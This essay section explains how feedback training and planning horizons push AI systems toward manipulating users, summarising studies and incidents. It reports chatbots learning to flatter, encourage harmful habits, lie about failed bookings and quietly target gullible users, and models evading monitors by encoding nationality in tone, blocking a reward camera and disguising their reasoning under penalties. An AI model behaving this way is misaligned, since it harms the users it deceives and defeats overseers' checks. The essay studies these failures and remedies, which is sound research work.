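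A system also benefits from influencing people less often when its horizon is shorter. Influence usually reduces its reward at first, because it could have spent the time on whatever the person already likes. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories, for example, benefits the system only from the third step.

Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse, that a long enough horizon can make influence worthwhile. Their theorem covers a person with two possible sets of values, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after the system has influenced her. Actions have predictable results, only a particular action in a particular state can change her, and she can't change back. Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an endless future, with each step scored by the values she has at the time. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

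r̄(π, *s*₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε

Here *s*₀ is the starting state, *s*₁ is the state just after the influence, and the maximum is over every policy π₀ that never changes her. Then, whenever the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes her.

This is because the system bears the loss from influencing someone once, but the benefit continues indefinitely. Suppose a site loses 500 minutes of a viewer's time by changing her taste, after which she watches two more minutes each evening (these numbers are invented). The site recovers the loss after 250 evenings. If she watched only one extra minute each evening, this would take 500 evenings, but a site with a long enough planning horizon would still change her taste.

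The theorem doesn't apply if influencing people reduces the reward the system gets from them in the long run. A short horizon can then do harm, because the system ignores that later loss. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as their example. To illustrate with invented numbers, a reader who trusts a news site spends 5 minutes on a good article and 8 minutes on clickbait. Once clickbait has disappointed her, she spends only 1 minute on anything there.

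| How the site chooses | What it shows over ten visits | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only the present visit | Clickbait on the first visit, after which she has lost interest | 8 + 9 × 1 = 17 |
| Never uses clickbait | Ten good articles | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Plans all ten visits together | Nine good articles, then clickbait | 9 × 5 + 8 = 53 |

The short-sighted site disillusions her at once by showing her clickbait, because clickbait brings 8 minutes and an article only 5. It gains nothing from her disillusionment, a side effect that falls beyond its planning horizon. Looking one visit further ahead would prevent this, since clickbait now would bring 8 + 1 = 9 minutes over the two visits, while an article now and clickbait next time would bring 5 + 8 = 13. If the site made a new two-visit plan at every visit, it would put the clickbait off for ever. The site that plans exactly ten visits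 uses clickbait on the last one, because its plan includes no later visits that her disillusionment could shorten.

No single horizon is safe against every kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues list twelve patterns in which a kind of influence can become possible, become worthwhile for the system, or stop being worthwhile as the horizon grows. They expect many kinds to be impossible at short horizons, then possible but not worthwhile, and finally worthwhile. Others are worthwhile only at medium horizons. For example, making users anxious might benefit a feed for six months and then drive them away. A horizon of one day or five years would discourage this, but a horizon of three months would not.

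A company can also bring back a long horizon unintentionally. Suppose its recommender optimises only for the next click, but every month engineers try several versions and keep the one that earned the most. This favours versions that happen to change users in ways that raise earnings over the month. Carroll and colleagues warned of this in 2023, and the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, which repeatedly copied its most successful networks, worked in much the same way.

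### Chatbots trained for approval

Training on human feedback often scores a chatbot one answer at a time, which is the shortest possible planning horizon. But a single answer can still influence the person rating it, because she gives her rating after reading the answer, when any flattery has already had its effect. Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore compare such training to both their myopic objective and their final one.

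The most direct experiments on this are in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to please simulated users. They wrote 28 kinds of scenario and generated about 128,000 opening situations from them. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs down. They trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second before the next round.

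| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

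The original model had safety training and rarely did these things, though it sometimes did in the advice setting. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in other models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. These users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and the background notes on them implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and did not rate such encouragement well. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

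Such targeting is hard to detect from averages. Among 1,000 users, 20 would get dangerous advice and 980 good advice. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

Not every definition would count all of this as manipulation. When the chatbot encourages a man who wants to keep drinking, his preferences do not change. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming", because the chatbot mostly exploits how people give ratings and does not change their lasting values. A definition based on large changes in preference might therefore exclude the therapy setting. Klenk's account would include it, because the chatbot chose its words for the rating they would get. The advice setting is closer to ordinary manipulation, because the users were undecided and the chatbot made them more likely to do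 something harmful.

### What filters and vetoes did

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they mixed examples from standard safety datasets into the training data. This reduced the harmful therapy replies only a little, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the chatbot was safer than it was.

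In the second, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, vetoed harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried giving GPT-4o-mini a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the chatbot could learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the veto let through. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and instead learned to ask people whether they really wanted to make the trip.

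That result is a problem for narrow definitions. Falsely claiming that a ticket is booked is plainly deceptive, and the customer will find out at the airport. But a considerate travel agent might also ask about the weather in New York, and a customer who stays home may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This complicates the suggestion, in the discussion of intent, that investigators could ask a language model what it is trying to do.

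The experiments show that such behaviour can arise but don't measure how often it does. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting the harmful choice led to a pleasant experience, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. Everything in the table needed a horizon of only one or two steps. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but training was too unstable at the longer horizons to test the theorem.

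### Sycophancy in released chatbots

Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

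The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Their approval was a poor check, because the update had trained the model to win approval. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Lengthening the horizon is also the usual remedy for clickbait, and it has the same strength and weakness there. If people tire of flattery, a longer horizon will penalize it. But a system with a longer horizon can also gain by changing what satisfies people, as Alice's assistant did when it soothed her worries about her health.

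A longer horizon also helps only if the harm eventually shows up in the feedback. *Position* (2026) describes users who became increasingly detached from reality while a chatbot affirmed their ideas. Their relatives thought the users had come to treat ordinary supportive language as evidence for those ideas. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Such potential also became more common over time, though that alone doesn't show that feedback training caused the increase.

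Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when feedback training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They start with a base model that gives answer *y* with probability π_base(*y*) and a learned reward *r*(*y*). If training maximises reward while keeping the model close to the base, the ideal result is

π(*y*) ∝ π_base(*y*) × e^(β*r*(*y*))

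where β measures how hard training pushes. Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user (invented numbers again). With β = 1, the model agrees 54% of the time, because 0.3e ÷ (0.3e + 0.7) ≈ 0.54. With β = 2, it agrees 76% of the time.

In general, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β*r*) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. Because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores, a few flattering answers that score extremely well can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to raters who prefer answers that share their view. In their experiments, reward gaps between agreeing and correcting answers were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

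Developers disagree about how far to trust users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love Reactions" that users can give a chatbot's answers. Across ten past updates, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of Love Reactions, which were also associated with users staying longer. But the paper advises against using the model alone, because it mainly captures positive tone.

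*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a production chatbot, went further and stopped training directly on predicted thumbs up. Users often gave no rating to a clarifying question and rated the final answer instead, so the prediction favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the prediction also rewarded flattery. The paper kept these predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. This weaker use doesn't remove the pressure entirely. Shapira and colleagues prove that picking the best-scoring of *N* answers also makes sycophancy more common if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest scores.

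*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a move in the opposite direction, from a learned reward model to users' actual feedback, in a recommender for the video app Kuaishou. A system can exploit a learned reward model by finding its errors, and the developers reasoned that actual feedback directly reflects real preferences. Time spent in the app rose by roughly 0.3% with either method. Using real feedback removes the errors of a model that predicts feedback, but it doesn't remove the incentive to influence the people who give it, such as the documentary viewer, whose feedback on clips is also real.

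### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A system trained only for the present step may be of little use for anything that requires planning. The method in *MONA*, the 2025 paper by Farquhar and colleagues, gets the foresight from an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action *a* in state *s* to maximise

*r*(*s*, *a*) + E[all later rewards]

*MONA* replaces the later rewards with *r*ᴬ, the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

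*r*(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Suppose a chatbot is treating a man's fear of lifts, and he fills in a questionnaire at the end of the month. Under ordinary training, if he reports less fear, every message that led to that result gets some of the credit, including any that made him eager to please. Under *MONA*, a psychologist scores each message by how much she expects it to help him, and no message gets credit for the questionnaire result. The chatbot can still learn a long treatment, but only if each step makes sense to the psychologist.

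The researchers tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which a bad program could pass. With *MONA*, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set.

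In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to pass the information through its tone. For a Welsh teacher, it described a $5,000 loan as small compared with her income. For an English teacher with identical finances, it added that she had very little money to spare. With *MONA*, the model scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

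The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the box going in, so an agent could score twice by blocking the camera first. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to do this. Agents with very short horizons sometimes failed the task when the researchers made the overseer's forecasts unreliable, but a slightly longer horizon fixed that without leading to cheating.

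In all three settings the cheating took several steps, and *MONA* prevented it without anyone having to detect it. None of the settings involved changing a person's mind, so the results support using the method against slow manipulation only by analogy.

*MONA* also doesn't prevent bad behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as their example. *MONA* could not have helped in the therapy and politics settings of Williams and colleagues, where each conversation lasted one turn. It might have helped in the advice setting, where the chatbot was rewarded through ratings that users gave after acting on its advice.

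The main drawback is that the system will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. A system whose training depended on those players' forecasts would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought better monitoring would be enough. They meant it for later systems whose plans people cannot follow.

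The overseer's forecast must also not depend on what actually happens. When the researchers replaced it with the outcome of a fixed copy of the model finishing the loan decision, the hidden signals about nationality came back. This requirement conflicts with Liang and colleagues' 2025 proposal to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. A rater who sees that the flattering business plan ended in bankruptcy will give it a lower score, but the reward then depends on outcomes again, which restores the incentive for plans that take several steps. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep the forecasts and deal with sycophancy by other means.

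### Penalties and hidden manipulation

The most obvious of those other means is to detect and penalise manipulation, but a penalty applies only to what the detector catches. Suppose a chatbot can earn 10 points of approval with a plain lie, 8 with subtle steering and 5 with an honest answer. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of lies and 10% of subtle steering, and that each detection deducts 10 points.

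| Answer | Approval | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Subtle steering | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Honest answer | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The penalty shifts what training favours from lying to subtle steering, much as the booking chatbot moved from lying to discouraging the trip. A penalty above 30 points would make training favour honesty, but if the detector never detected subtle steering, no penalty would be large enough. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers, the penalty would have to exceed 60 points, and above 100 training would favour giving no answer at all, which is over-restriction.

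The evidence on real models is consistent with this. According to *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), penalising models for writing down plans to cheat has led them to disguise their reasoning, and penalties based on their internal activity can have a similar effect. A large enough penalty, or a strict enough limit on how far training may change the model, prevented this effect when the penalty was based on internal activity. A penalty can therefore work if the detector has some chance of catching every form of the behaviour.

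Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. But their loan experiment is ambiguous evidence for this, because in one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still left it out. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before the training began.

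Penalizing detected manipulation during training therefore leaves an incentive for manipulation that the detector misses. A company could instead use the detector only to check the finished model, which would make the detector more likely to keep working. But if the company discarded every version that failed and released the first that passed, it would still be selecting, more slowly, for versions whose manipulation the detector misses.

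### Manipulation learned from text

None of these methods changes what a model has already learned by imitation. Predicting one word, or part of a word, at a time is an extremely short horizon, yet a language model trained this way can write coherent paragraphs and reproduce a guilt trip that builds over ten messages. If it learned the guilt trip from novels, developers have no reward for manipulation to remove.

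Incentives still affect how common the imitated behaviour becomes. In the training that Williams and colleagues used, a chatbot samples answers it might already give and learns which ones are rewarded. If the base model never produced a guilt trip, this training would have none to reinforce. Similarly, in the calculation by Shapira and colleagues, a base model that almost never agrees with false beliefs barely changes.

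Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty for agreement. In the invented example, subtracting 1 point from each agreeing answer would make the two kinds of answer score the same. The model would then agree with false beliefs 30% of the time, the same rate as before training on the reward, no matter how strongly that training optimized for it. To lower that rate, developers would have to change the text the model learns from or train it to correct people.
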